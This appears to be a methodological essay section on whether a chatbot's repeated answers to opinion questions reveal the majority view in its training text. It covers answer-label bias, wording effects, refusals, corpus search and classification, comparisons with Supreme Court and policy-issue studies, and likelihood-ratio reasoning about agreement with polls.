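Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot about an invented tax in four ways, 100 times each.

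| Wording | Support | Oppose | Refusal or no position | Support among answers that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support the tax? A. Yes B. No | 71 | 24 | 5 | 75% |
| Do you support the tax? A. No B. Yes | 44 | 50 | 6 | 47% |
| Do you oppose the tax? A. Yes B. No | 38 | 57 | 5 | 40% |
| What do you think of the tax? (free text) | 22 | 16 | 62 | 58% |

If the researcher had used only the first wording, they would report 75% support with a margin of about ±9 points, which looks like a clear majority. Reversing the options removes the majority, and asking about opposition gives 40% support. In all three multiple-choice versions, the chatbot chose option A more often than option B. Option A means support in the first version and opposition in the other two, so a preference for A could explain much of the difference.

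The four shares have a standard deviation of 15 points, and chance alone would produce about 6. Their mean is 55%, but with so few wordings the 95% margin for that mean is about ±24 points. The range from 31% to 79% includes both a majority for the tax and a majority against it, so the researcher should withdraw the claim that the model mostly supports the tax. Without a reliable majority in the answers, the researcher can't use them to infer a majority in the corpus. In the free-text version, the chatbot's most common response was to take no side, which is another reason for caution.

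If the four shares had been 78%, 71%, 74% and 69%, the mean would have been 73% with a margin of about ±6, and the claim about the model would have held. Post-training could still have made the four shares agree.

### The pull of the letter A

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gives the main warning about multiple-choice questions. The researchers tested 43 models with 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. They read the probability of each answer letter directly, so there was no sampling error.

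With the options in their original order, the spread of a model's answers depended more on the model than on the question. Americans' answers split about evenly when they are asked their sex, and the great majority answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, but a given model's answers were about equally spread on both questions. The letters labelling the options explained much of this. All the models had a substantial bias involving the option labelled A, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to put nearly all their probability on one letter. The bias was about as strong after post-training as before.

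The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. The base models' answers became nearly uniform on every question, whatever the model's size or training data. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but they weren't consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

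Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the effects of an answer's letter and its position separately, and found that both mattered. When they replaced the label B with I, small models favoured I. They suggest this is because "A" and "I" are common first words in English sentences. If they are right, the answers did reflect the training text, but through the frequency of a word that happened to match a label.

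The researchers found similar patterns in the opinion polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Models appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. A model can therefore resemble a group even if that group's views are not common in the training text.

### Why an even split says nothing about the corpus

When the order of the options is randomised, a model that always chooses A produces a 50/50 result, because each view is option A half the time. A model that guesses because it can't follow the format also produces 50/50. A 50/50 result therefore doesn't show on its own that the training text is evenly divided.

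Randomising which option is labelled A can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would support a tax in 70% of its answers if the options had no labels, which is odds of 7 to 3, and that labelling an option A multiplies its odds by 50. The model then supports the tax in 99% of its answers when support is option A and 4% when it is option B, for an average of 52%. For a model that would support the tax 30% of the time without labels, the average is 48%. Randomising removes the bias towards A, but it also reduces the difference between the two models from 40 points to 4.

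If the label multiplied the odds by a constant, a researcher with exact probabilities could recover the 70% from the geometric mean of the two odds. A hundred draws would be too few to measure a probability of 99% precisely enough for this. The near-uniform answers in the census test are therefore no evidence of whether the corpus was balanced. The questions were also about an unnamed person, so it isn't clear which text could have contained a majority answer.

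### Moral dilemmas with new labels

Labels can also create apparent moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's study of a self-driving car whose brakes fail and which must harm one of two groups. Using Llama 2 7B and 50,000 scenarios, they got almost the same results. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences between kinds of people almost entirely reversed.

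The problem came partly from the scenarios. Takemoto's software had distributed the groups unevenly, so choosing Case 1 counted as a preference for saving more people about three times as often as it counted as a preference for saving fewer. A model that tended to answer "Case 1" regardless of the scenario could therefore appear to favor saving more people on moral grounds.

Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested four open models with 16 prompts, which combined eight formats with two pairs of labels.

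| Model | Choices that changed with the new labels alone | Scenarios with the same choice under all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 12.6% |

Some of these changes are probably sampling noise, because the temperature was 0.6, and the comparison has no baseline of repeated identical prompts to measure that noise. But noise can't explain all of them, because for Llama 3.1 70B, putting double bars between the parts of the prompt changed 11% of choices, while swapping the two case labels changed 37%. The models could also follow the format, since their accuracy was high across the different prompts when one option killed people and the other spared them.

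In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, Shi and Scherrer (2024) gave 28 models about 1,400 moral choices, half of them clear (whether to stop for a pedestrian) and half ambiguous (whether to help a dying mother end her life). Each choice appeared in three phrasings and two orders. They measured certainty, which is how reliably a model chose the same action within one form of the question, and consistency, which is how well its choices agreed across all six forms. A model that always chose the first option would be certain but inconsistent, because its chosen action would change with the order.

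Most models chose the common-sense action in clear cases and divided about evenly in ambiguous ones. A few large commercial models had firm, consistent and similar preferences even in ambiguous cases, which Shi and Scherrer suggest may come from training on human preferences. Consistency across wordings therefore rules out some effects of the prompt, but it doesn't show that an opinion came from the corpus.

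In one supposedly clear case, 11 of the 28 models chose to fake a foul in basketball. From this result, Shi and Scherrer speculate that such behaviour is common in the training text, but they did not count how often it appears there.

### What has changed in newer models

Larger and newer models often give steadier answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that order and labels mostly had small effects, except in GPT-5-mini, where order moved yes-or-no answers by up to 23 points. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), a model usually gave the same judgment of someone's conduct or opinion for four out of five plain paraphrases. Those paraphrases changed little more than "comment on" to "share your thoughts on", so they were an easier test than negating the question.

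In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations. For each of 20 moral dilemmas, Huang asked the models separately whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. A model with a settled view should answer yes to one question and no to the other. When it doesn't, the cause could be the word "yes", the position of that word on the page, or a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these independently and measured the effect of each on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

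Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total pull of 0.91 towards "no", with 0.70 due to the word itself and 0.21 to its position. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased in the same test, with a pull of 0.08, but when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. Reversing the printed order would not have revealed this pull, because the affirmative verdict remains in the question whichever option comes first. Extended reasoning weakened only some of the biases, and every configuration had at least one statistically detectable effect.

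The effects were largest on dilemmas where a model had only a slight preference and disappeared where its preference was strong. Narrow majorities are therefore the most likely to depend on the wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found a related pattern in 2,939 everyday moral conflicts and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. Alterations were more likely to change a model's verdict when its repeated answers to the original version were less consistent. So disagreement between repeats is a useful warning, but Nguyen and Ahmad's Claude result shows that agreement guarantees little.

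Huang also found that graded ratings, yes-or-no answers balanced over opposite forms, and free-text decisions ranked the dilemmas similarly. The free-text results typically correlated at 0.87 with each of the other two. Two models that sorted the free-text decisions agreed on 99.3% of them. So with recent models, a researcher can often measure a position that doesn't depend on one answer format. But the models in this study had to choose between two actions, and a chatbot allowed to write freely about a political issue often takes no side.

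### Refusals are not agreement

In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions. Software that counted refusals as answers would have rated the model perfectly stable, but Nguyen and Ahmad recorded its stability as undefined.

Other studies leave refusals out. Oh and Demberg discarded invalid answers, and Tjuatja and colleagues kept asking until they got a valid letter. Leaving refusals out can create a majority. Suppose 100 draws contain 30 answers in favour of a tax, 10 against and 60 refusals. Among the answers that take a side, 75% are in favour. But if the model learned in post-training to refuse mainly where it would otherwise have opposed the tax, its answers before post-training could have been 70% against. The counts can't show whether this happened, so the researcher should report all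 three.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because one model had refused to answer the survey's original question, "How important is God". The new wording made this the least reliable of their ten questions. When they went back to the original wording, it became the sixth least reliable, and the question about abortion became the least reliable.

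### Counting draws or asking for percentages

A researcher could ask the model to state a distribution instead of sampling its answers repeatedly. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that stated distributions were more accurate than sampled answers for the larger post-trained models they tested.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three open post-trained models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a national group would. They compared the percentages each model stated with the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, calling the first the model's knowledge and the second its behaviour. On average, the two measures gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions. Letter probabilities are not the same as how often a model gives each answer in repeated free-text responses, and the letter labels themselves may account for part of the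 gap.

The stated percentages were closer to the survey results, with similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80 for the letter probabilities. They scored higher because they were spread out more like people's answers, while the letter probabilities concentrated too heavily on one or two options. Neither method was consistently better at identifying the public's most common answer, so someone who only wants to know the majority position gains less from asking for percentages than one would expect from the similarity scores.

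Those scores can also be high for the wrong reason. When Olmo 3.1 stated percentages without playing any national role, Mongolia's survey results were the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, which produces the same effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

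A model's internal activity may contain still more information about opinion. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang tested this for 22 demographic groups in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used probes, which are usually small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The distributions recovered by the probes matched human answers 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs did. The researchers traced the gap to the final step, which turns internal activity into probabilities for tokens. This suggests that a model's answers can be a poor guide even to what it has learned about opinion. If the probes were trained on human survey answers, as probes of this kind normally are, some of the improvement may come from that training.

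Both studies judged success by agreement with people's survey answers, and neither compared the results with the balance of views in a corpus. These can easily differ. Suppose a corpus contains ten news reports of a poll that found 62% support for a tax, along with a thousand opinion pieces, 900 of which oppose it. A model that learned the poll result could correctly report 62% support, but that figure wouldn't match the balance of the opinion pieces. Asking the model to estimate the balance of its training text wouldn't solve the problem, because pretraining never requires a model to count documents. A model's stated distribution may therefore reflect poll results it learned, and it shouldn't replace a count of the views in the text.

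## Comparing the answers with the training text

A consistent answer across many wordings of a question shows which position a model takes. To find out whether most of the training text takes the same position, a researcher has to find the documents on the issue, classify the position of each one, and compare the share of documents that take each position with the share of the model's answers that do.

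This direct test is possible only where developers have published the training corpus. The best-known examples are OLMo, trained on Dolma; Pythia, trained on the Pile; and Falcon, trained mainly on a collection of web pages called RefinedWeb.

### Finding the documents

Searching trillions of words requires a special index. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in this list, so the tool can count them by finding the first and the last. It can also return documents that contain phrases combined with "and" and "or". *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a more compact index to extend exact search to internet-scale collections. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) lists other tools, including WIMBD, which searches several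 widely used corpora, and one for the ROOTS corpus that also finds inexact matches.

The same index can show what a model would predict if it did nothing but copy frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining models, gives the formula. The software takes the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus and counts what follows it:

probability of the next token = count(ending + next token) / count(ending)

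For "The new tax is", this gives the exact shares of cases in the corpus where the next word is "fair" or "unfair". It is the cleanest check of step 2 for a single phrase, but it doesn't show how many documents take each position. A search for "the new tax is fair" also finds "nobody believes the new tax is fair", and it misses text that supports the tax in other words. OLMoTrace, a related tool, finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training text. This can suggest where a phrase came from, but it doesn't show whether most documents agree with it.

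To count positions, a researcher needs whole documents. Keyword search suits narrow questions, but the choice of keywords also affects which writers the search finds. Searches for "illegal aliens" and "undocumented immigrants" would probably return the two sides of the immigration debate in very different proportions.

Random sampling avoids this problem, but most of the sampled text is irrelevant. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew about 300,000 documents at random from the main corpus used to train OLMo 2 and found 1,001 that took a side on restricting migration. That is enough to estimate the share on each side to within about 3 percentage points, if the documents were classified correctly. A sample of this size might contain no relevant documents for a question as narrow as a single court ruling.

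### Classifying and counting

Researchers use language models to classify the training documents because there are hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to read. If the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on both sides of an issue, the measured share for each side moves towards 50%. For example, if 60% of the documents support a tax and the classifier mislabels 10% of the documents on each side, the measured support is 58%. Uneven mistakes can distort the result more. If the classifier mislabels 20% of the supporting documents and 5% of the opposing ones, the measured support is 50%.

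Neutral documents are a bigger source of error because there are so many of them. Suppose 30 of 1,000 documents support a tax, 10 oppose it and 960 take no side. A classifier finds two thirds of the documents on each side and mislabels only 2% of the neutral ones as taking a side. It therefore finds 20 supporting documents and about 7 opposing ones, and mislabels about 19 neutral ones. If the mislabeled documents are split evenly between the two sides, the count is about 30 to 16, and a majority of three to one shrinks to less than two to one. If the classifier labels them all as opposing the tax, the count is 20 to 26 and the majority is reversed.

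This comparison also depends on the unit of counting. Pretraining gives more weight to long and repeated documents, but both studies below count documents or average over them.

### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison using 32 US Supreme Court decisions on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. The questions came from an existing survey in which 1,500 to 2,158 Americans per case chose between two positions. The researchers could therefore compare each model with both a corpus and the public on the same questions.

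The researchers tested eight post-trained models: two versions each of OLMo and Llama 3, plus Gemma, BLOOMZ, T0 and GPT-4o. Each model answered every question 30 times at temperature 1, five times for each of six prompts. The prompts combined three formats with both orders of the answer options. A model's score on a case was the share of its answers that agreed with the Court.

For the training text, the researchers used five public corpora: Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile. Only the OLMo models had training data that exactly matched one of these. For Llama 3, T0 and BLOOMZ, the researchers used the closest public approximation. They did not know what data Gemma or GPT-4o had been trained on.

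The researchers searched the corpora for topic keywords together with the names of the parties. For a 2008 case about execution methods, for example, they used "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". Searching Dolma this way produced 57 to 2,005 usable documents per case. Including the parties' names keeps out irrelevant pages, but it probably also favours journalists and lawyers over people who argue about executions without citing a case.

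Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5, or marked it as unrelated. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a human annotator's, compared with 0.76 between two human annotators' ratings on a smaller sample, so the model did fairly well on a task that people also find difficult. One document retrieved for a case about handgun bans is a history of Barack Obama's record on gun control. It reports gun owners' fears and Obama's proposals without openly arguing for either side.

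It is hard to tell from the results what most of the documents say, partly because the researchers averaged the ratings and rescaled the average to a probability instead of counting the documents on each side. If 65 documents are rated 2 and 35 are rated 5, the average is 3.05, which is just on the supporting side even though most of the documents oppose the decision.

They also left out long documents, because Llama 3 could take only about 4,000 words at a time. For a case about adoption by gay couples, 59 of the 113 matching documents in Dolma were short enough. The 113 documents averaged about 11,100 words and the 59 about 1,350, so the ratings covered about half of the documents but only about 6% of the words. The researchers checked that the average ratings were stable when they repeatedly left out a random fifth of the retrieved documents. This check can't detect bias from the keywords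 or the length limit.

The OLMo models' answers correlated with the ratings for Dolma at 0.57 for the version trained on example dialogues, and at 0.63 for the version also trained on human preferences. Both correlations were highly significant. The square of 0.63 is 0.40, so the ratings account for about 40% of the variation in that model's answers across the cases. The relationship is clear, but the answers in many individual cases could still contradict the ratings.

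T0's answers matched C4, which approximates its training text, better than they matched the other corpora, but not significantly. BLOOMZ's answers matched none of its corpora, perhaps because it had learned from text in many languages. The other six models' answers correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. Of the eight models, only Llama 3 70B and T0 gave answers that correlated significantly with surveyed opinion.

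The views in a model's training text often differ from the public's, so a model can match the text without matching the public. In at least 12 of the 32 cases, the average document in Dolma and the majority of survey respondents were on opposite sides. For example, 79% of respondents agreed with the Court's decision to allow lethal injection, while the documents on that case opposed it on average, with a mean rating of 2.25.

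In this comparison, a high rating always counts as support for the Court. But in the example prompt for the handgun case, a high rating means that a document supports letting state and local governments ban handguns, which is the position the Court rejected. Unless the researchers reversed those ratings afterwards, support for handgun bans is counted as support for the Court.

### When one correlation looks higher than another

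Llama 3 70B's answers had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with the Democrats in the survey. Both numbers are imprecise because there were only 32 cases. The 95% intervals are about 0.22 to 0.74 for RedPajama and 0.16 to 0.71 for the Democrats, so the small difference does not reliably show that the model follows the text more closely than the voters.

Comparing the two intervals isn't quite right either, because both correlations use the same 32 sets of answers. If the model happens to answer one case oddly, both correlations change. How similarly they change depends on how much the corpus and the voters resemble each other.

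Xu and colleagues therefore used the Williams test, which compares the model's correlation with the corpus to its correlation with the voters. Using the number of cases and the correlation between the corpus and the voters, the test estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the model were equally close to both. Other things being equal, a smaller difference can be statistically significant when the corpus and the voters are strongly correlated, because chance then affects both of the model's correlations in much the same way.

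By this test, both OLMo models and GPT-4o were significantly closer to Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than to the groups of people. For Llama 3 70B, the test found no significant difference between its closeness to RedPajama and its closeness to the Democrats.

T0's only significant correlation was with the general public. The test showed that T0 was closer to the public than to the justices, but it could not establish that T0 was closer to the public than to the Democrats or to any of the corpora. This result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the claim that models follow their training text.

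### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues have revised their study since 2025 and now use newer models. They chose OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, from three model families whose pretraining corpora don't overlap. For OLMo 3, they also examined the post-training data. They left out code and mathematics, drew random samples, removed text that wasn't in English, and had two language models classify the remaining documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

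| Text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, most of pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, end of pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3's example dialogues | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3's preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents were more common everywhere. On news articles that people had labelled, the classifiers identified only 59% of the left-leaning ones but 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may have undercounted the left. They also misclassified 14% of the neutral articles. The error rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, because the classifiers labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political, but even a small error rate could account for a good part of that 6%.

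The researchers also counted pages by news outlet, which avoids classifying documents. In Dolma 3, pages from well-known left-leaning US outlets outnumbered pages from right-leaning ones by more than five to one. Most outlets on their list lean left, which inflates this ratio. An earlier version of the paper corrected for that and put the left's share at 59% to 65%, depending on the corpus.

The comparison with the models used eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini decided whether each politically engaged document supported or opposed a policy, or did neither. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the corpus's score on an issue is

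(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 to 1. Two human annotators often disagreed about the same task. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.48 for restrictive financial policy to 0.89 for environmental protection.

The researchers scored the models on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six wordings, including a negation and a reversed version, and presented each wording with 12 sets of instructions. They sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 for each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They used these answers to give each model a score between −1 and 1 on every issue. A score near zero can mean that a model kept changing its answer.

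The average correlation between the models' scores and those of their training data was 0.88. For Pythia it was 0.66, below the threshold of about 0.71 for statistical significance with eight issues. If a single model had a correlation of 0.88, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.46 to 0.98. The 2,160 answers per statement don't narrow this interval much, because the correlation is still calculated from only eight issues.

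### A perfect correlation with the wrong majority

A correlation measures whether the model is more supportive on the issues where the corpus is more supportive. It doesn't measure the overall level of support, which determines which side has the majority. Suppose a corpus and a model have these scores on three issues.

| Issue | Corpus score | Model score | Support in the corpus | Support in the answers |
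|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 0.1 | 35% | 55% |
| B | −0.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 60% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 55% | 75% |

The model's score is 0.4 higher than the corpus's on all three issues, so the correlation is 1. But inferring the corpus's majority view from the model's answers would give the wrong result on two of them. Post-training that made a model more agreeable about everything could have this effect.

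The inference holds only if the model's answers match the majority position in the corpus on each issue. Ceron and colleagues published the counts of supporting and opposing documents, so readers can check this. The table shows the share of documents in favour among those that take a side.

| Policy | Dolma (OLMo 2) | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 80% | 79% | 77% |
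| Liberal society (civil rights, minority protections) | 79% | 76% | 75% |
| Expanded welfare state | 77% | 68% | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | 62% | 61% | 59% |
| Law and order | 42% | 43% | 42% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | 24% | 26% | 27% |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts, debt reduction) | 22% | 29% | 27% |

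The models generally lean the same way as the documents on the six issues with the clearest majorities, which is better evidence for the inference than the correlation of 0.88. On law and order, the models hardly lean either way, so their answers don't indicate a majority. The inference fails for Pythia on migration, the issue on which its corpus, the Pile, is most evenly divided. Pythia leans slightly towards restriction, while the documents oppose restriction by 533 to 459.

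The model may not be wrong. A margin of 533 to 459 is probably too large to be due to chance in sampling, but the classifier's mistakes could easily produce it, and so could counting documents instead of words.

Changing the classifier reversed one of the eight majorities. An earlier version of the paper used Llama 3.1 70B as the classifier and found that the pretraining documents leaned against an open foreign policy, although the base models supported it. With the newer classifiers, 62% of the documents in Dolma that take a side are in favour. The average correlation was 0.87 before and 0.88 after, though the later figure also includes a newer OLMo. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would have missed the reversal.

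The researchers had attributed the original mismatch to a difference in subject. Most of the foreign policy statements concerned the European Union, while the documents covered subjects such as the Middle East, the war in Ukraine and Guantánamo Bay. The subjects still differ, even though the two majorities now agree. Someone can support European integration and oppose American alliances, so the answers and documents may both favor an "open foreign policy" while expressing opinions about different things.

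The choice of issues also raises the correlation. The researchers coded support for four of the policies as left-wing and support for the other four as right-wing. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose a corpus has scores of 0.2 and 0.6 on two left-wing policies and −0.2 and −0.6 on two right-wing ones, while a model has 0.6, 0.2, −0.6 and −0.2. The correlation is 0.6. If every score is recoded so that positive means left-wing, the correlation becomes −1, because the model leans left most strongly on the policies where the corpus does so least. Much of the 0.88 may therefore be due to the models and their corpora both leaning left.

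The 32 court cases are less vulnerable to this, because supporting the Court was sometimes the liberal position and sometimes the conservative one, though not equally often. But Xu and colleagues report the match between models and corpora as correlations, and readers can't tell from these how often OLMo's most common answer agreed with the majority of documents in Dolma. A study testing the inference should report how many majorities match, the average gap in percentage points, and how many mismatches occur on nearly evenly split issues.

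### A match with more than one source

Even when a model's answers match its corpus on every issue, they may match other corpora just as well. The average correlation between the four pretraining corpora was 0.96, higher than the average between models and their own training data. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlated at 0.997. The published counts for Dolma and the Pile still correlate at about 0.97 when every score is recoded so that positive means left-wing, so the coding does not fully explain the similarity.

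GPT-4o's answers on the court cases matched Dolma significantly, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the model was trained on. This may be because most developers draw on the same web. The match suggests that answers carry some information about the political balance of web text in general, but it can't establish which corpus a model learned from, or that the corpus produced the match.

The two studies differ on post-training data, another possible source. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training data. But they found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in the example dialogues and only 10 in the preference data, so they could easily have missed a relationship.

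Ceron and colleagues looked at broad issues instead of individual cases and found that the post-training data leaned further left than the pretraining corpora. In OLMo 2's example dialogues, 97% of the documents that took a side supported a liberal society, compared with 79% in Dolma. In the earlier version of the paper, the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a correlation of 0.88 with Dolma. After each of the first two stages of post-training, the model's correlation with that stage's data was 0.93.

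They argue that pretraining is probably the main influence, since the base models already lean in the same directions and post-training data contains less political text. That is plausible, but their design can't separate the two influences in a post-trained model, because both kinds of data mostly favour the same side. A small amount of data can also have a large effect if the model is trained on it last. Some of the left-leaning text in post-training may not be political argument in the usual sense. Its common topics include stereotypes, respect and inclusive language, which are typical of examples that teach an assistant to avoid offence.

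Because the classifiers are also language models, they may make the corpus appear closer to the model's answers than it is. This happens if a classifier reads an ambiguous document the way a similar model would answer the question. In the court study, Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the models tested. Comparing the classifier with human annotators limits this problem but doesn't remove it, especially where the annotators disagree.

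Neither study shows that the text caused the answers. The causal evidence comes from experiments that change the text, such as the one in which Waight and colleagues gave a model more state media articles.

### Models with hidden corpora

When a developer publishes a model's weights but not its training text, a researcher can measure how well the model predicts different texts. A standard measure is perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss and is lower for text the model predicts better. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) found that the higher a base model's perplexity on a party's text, the worse its post-trained version translated that text. The paper concludes that such political differences come from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects them.

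A researcher could compare the perplexity of paired sentences that differ only in the position they express. But perplexity is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so it can't provide an independent count of what the training text says. It also depends on style and vocabulary, so a party's manifestos will have a higher perplexity if they use unusual words, even if most of the corpus agrees with the party.

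For a fully closed model, researchers usually substitute a public corpus that probably overlaps with the hidden one. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tried this with models that prefer some news sources over others. It searched a range of public corpora and counted the documents that contained both a source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings of the sources. The hidden corpora may differ from the public ones, or a count of that phrase may be a poor measure of a source's reputation, and nobody can tell which without the hidden data.

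When a closed model's training text is unavailable, a researcher can get better evidence by first testing the same question on an open model with a public corpus, such as OLMo, which was trained on Dolma. If OLMo's repeated answers don't match the majority view in Dolma, there is little reason to trust GPT-6's repeated answers as a guide to its training text on that question. If they do match, and several public corpora have the same clear majority, the hidden corpus probably has it too. But this estimate comes mainly from counting documents in the public corpora, and the closed model's answers add little to it.

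## Using agreement with known public attitudes as evidence

Nobody outside the company can count the positions in a closed chatbot's training text, so many researchers compare its answers with opinion polls, which show where most people stand on issues like abortion or immigration. If the chatbot's most common answer matches the majority view on many questions, luck is a poor explanation. It seems more natural that the chatbot learned the majority view from what people wrote, and the researcher then feels entitled to trust its answers on other questions too.

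Testing a method on cases with known answers is good practice, but a poll measures people's opinions, and the researcher wants to know about text. Checking the method against polls is therefore like testing a bathroom scale with a tape measure. Taller people are usually heavier, so a working scale will mostly agree with the tape, but so will a device that responds only to height. Similarly, a method that tracks public opinion rather than the training text would also agree with polls.

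The argument therefore also depends on the majority view in the training text matching the majority view of the public on the test questions. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), which compares models with exit polls from the 2024 US presidential election, comes close to stating this assumption. It suggests that news, social media and opinion pieces may give models a more representative sample of public sentiment than pollsters can get by phone or through survey panels.

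The assumption that the public's answer matches the majority view in the corpus failed in at least 12 of Xu and colleagues' 32 court cases. A model that always gave the public's answer would have matched the survey perfectly but contradicted the corpus's majority view in those cases.

The assumption also undermines the reason for asking the model. If the majority view in the training text always matched the public's, a researcher could learn it from the poll. The model's answers would add information only where no poll exists or where the text and the public differ, and agreement with polls on ordinary questions gives little reason to trust the answers in either case.

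### Other reasons for a match

A model can learn the public's view from polls reported in its corpus, even if most of the opinion pieces there express a different view. It may also have memorised survey data. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) point out in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that researchers still can't tell whether models do well on major American surveys by generalising or by recalling memorised data.

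Shor and colleagues also found that models can use party affiliation as a shortcut, without remembering a poll or reflecting the balance of the text. They compared 18 models with a large survey of Americans' policy opinions, giving the models profiles of the respondents. The models relied heavily on each person's party. A model can answer with the positions Democrats or Republicans are expected to hold, and combining those answers in the right proportions will often produce a result near the national figure. The estimates were also unstable, since changing only the order of the facts in a profile could shift estimated national opinion by ten points or more.

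Post-training can also make a model's answers match public attitudes, because raters tend to reward widely acceptable views. In the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, only about 10% of participants wanted the law to ban abortion in every case. A chatbot that had learned to avoid extreme positions would agree with the other 90%, whatever its corpus contained. A small difference in reward is enough to reverse a majority inherited from pretraining, as we saw from the reward formula.

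Finally, many questions are easy to match because people mostly agree on them. Almost everyone opposes child labour, including most writers and raters. A test made up of such questions will show a high match rate whichever explanation is correct.

### What eighteen matches out of twenty are worth

The rule for comparing two explanations is

odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the result under one explanation / probability under the other)

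The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is near 1, the result hardly matters, however impressive it looks.

Suppose a chatbot's majority answer matches the public's on 18 of 20 ordinary poll questions. Coin flips would do that well only about once in 5,000 tries, but nobody thinks the chatbot is flipping coins. The serious alternative is that it learned public opinion from reported polls. Say that its answers would match the public 85% of the time if they followed the majority of the text and the text usually agreed with the public, and 80% of the time if they came from polls. The ratio is

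(0.85 / 0.80)¹⁸ × (0.15 / 0.20)² ≈ 2.98 × 0.56 ≈ 1.7

So the result favours the view that the model follows its training text, but only by 1.7 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now give that view a probability of 63%. A perfect 20 matches would raise the ratio only to 3.4 to 1, and 16 matches would count slightly against the view.

Now suppose the researcher finds six questions on which the text and the public are known to disagree. If the answers follow the text, they should rarely match the public, say 20% of the time, allowing for errors. If they come from polls, they should still match 80% of the time. With one match and five mismatches, the ratio is

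(0.20 / 0.80)¹ × (0.80 / 0.20)⁵ = 4⁴ = 256

| Matches with the public, out of six | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | Following the text, 4,096 to 1 |
| 1 | Following the text, 256 to 1 |
| 2 | Following the text, 16 to 1 |
| 3 | Neither |
| 4 | Repeating polls, 16 to 1 |
| 5 | Repeating polls, 256 to 1 |
| 6 | Repeating polls, 4,096 to 1 |

On these questions, disagreement with the public, rather than agreement, supports the inference. If the answers do follow the text, it would typically take about seven of these questions to reach a ratio of 256, compared with about 660 ordinary ones.

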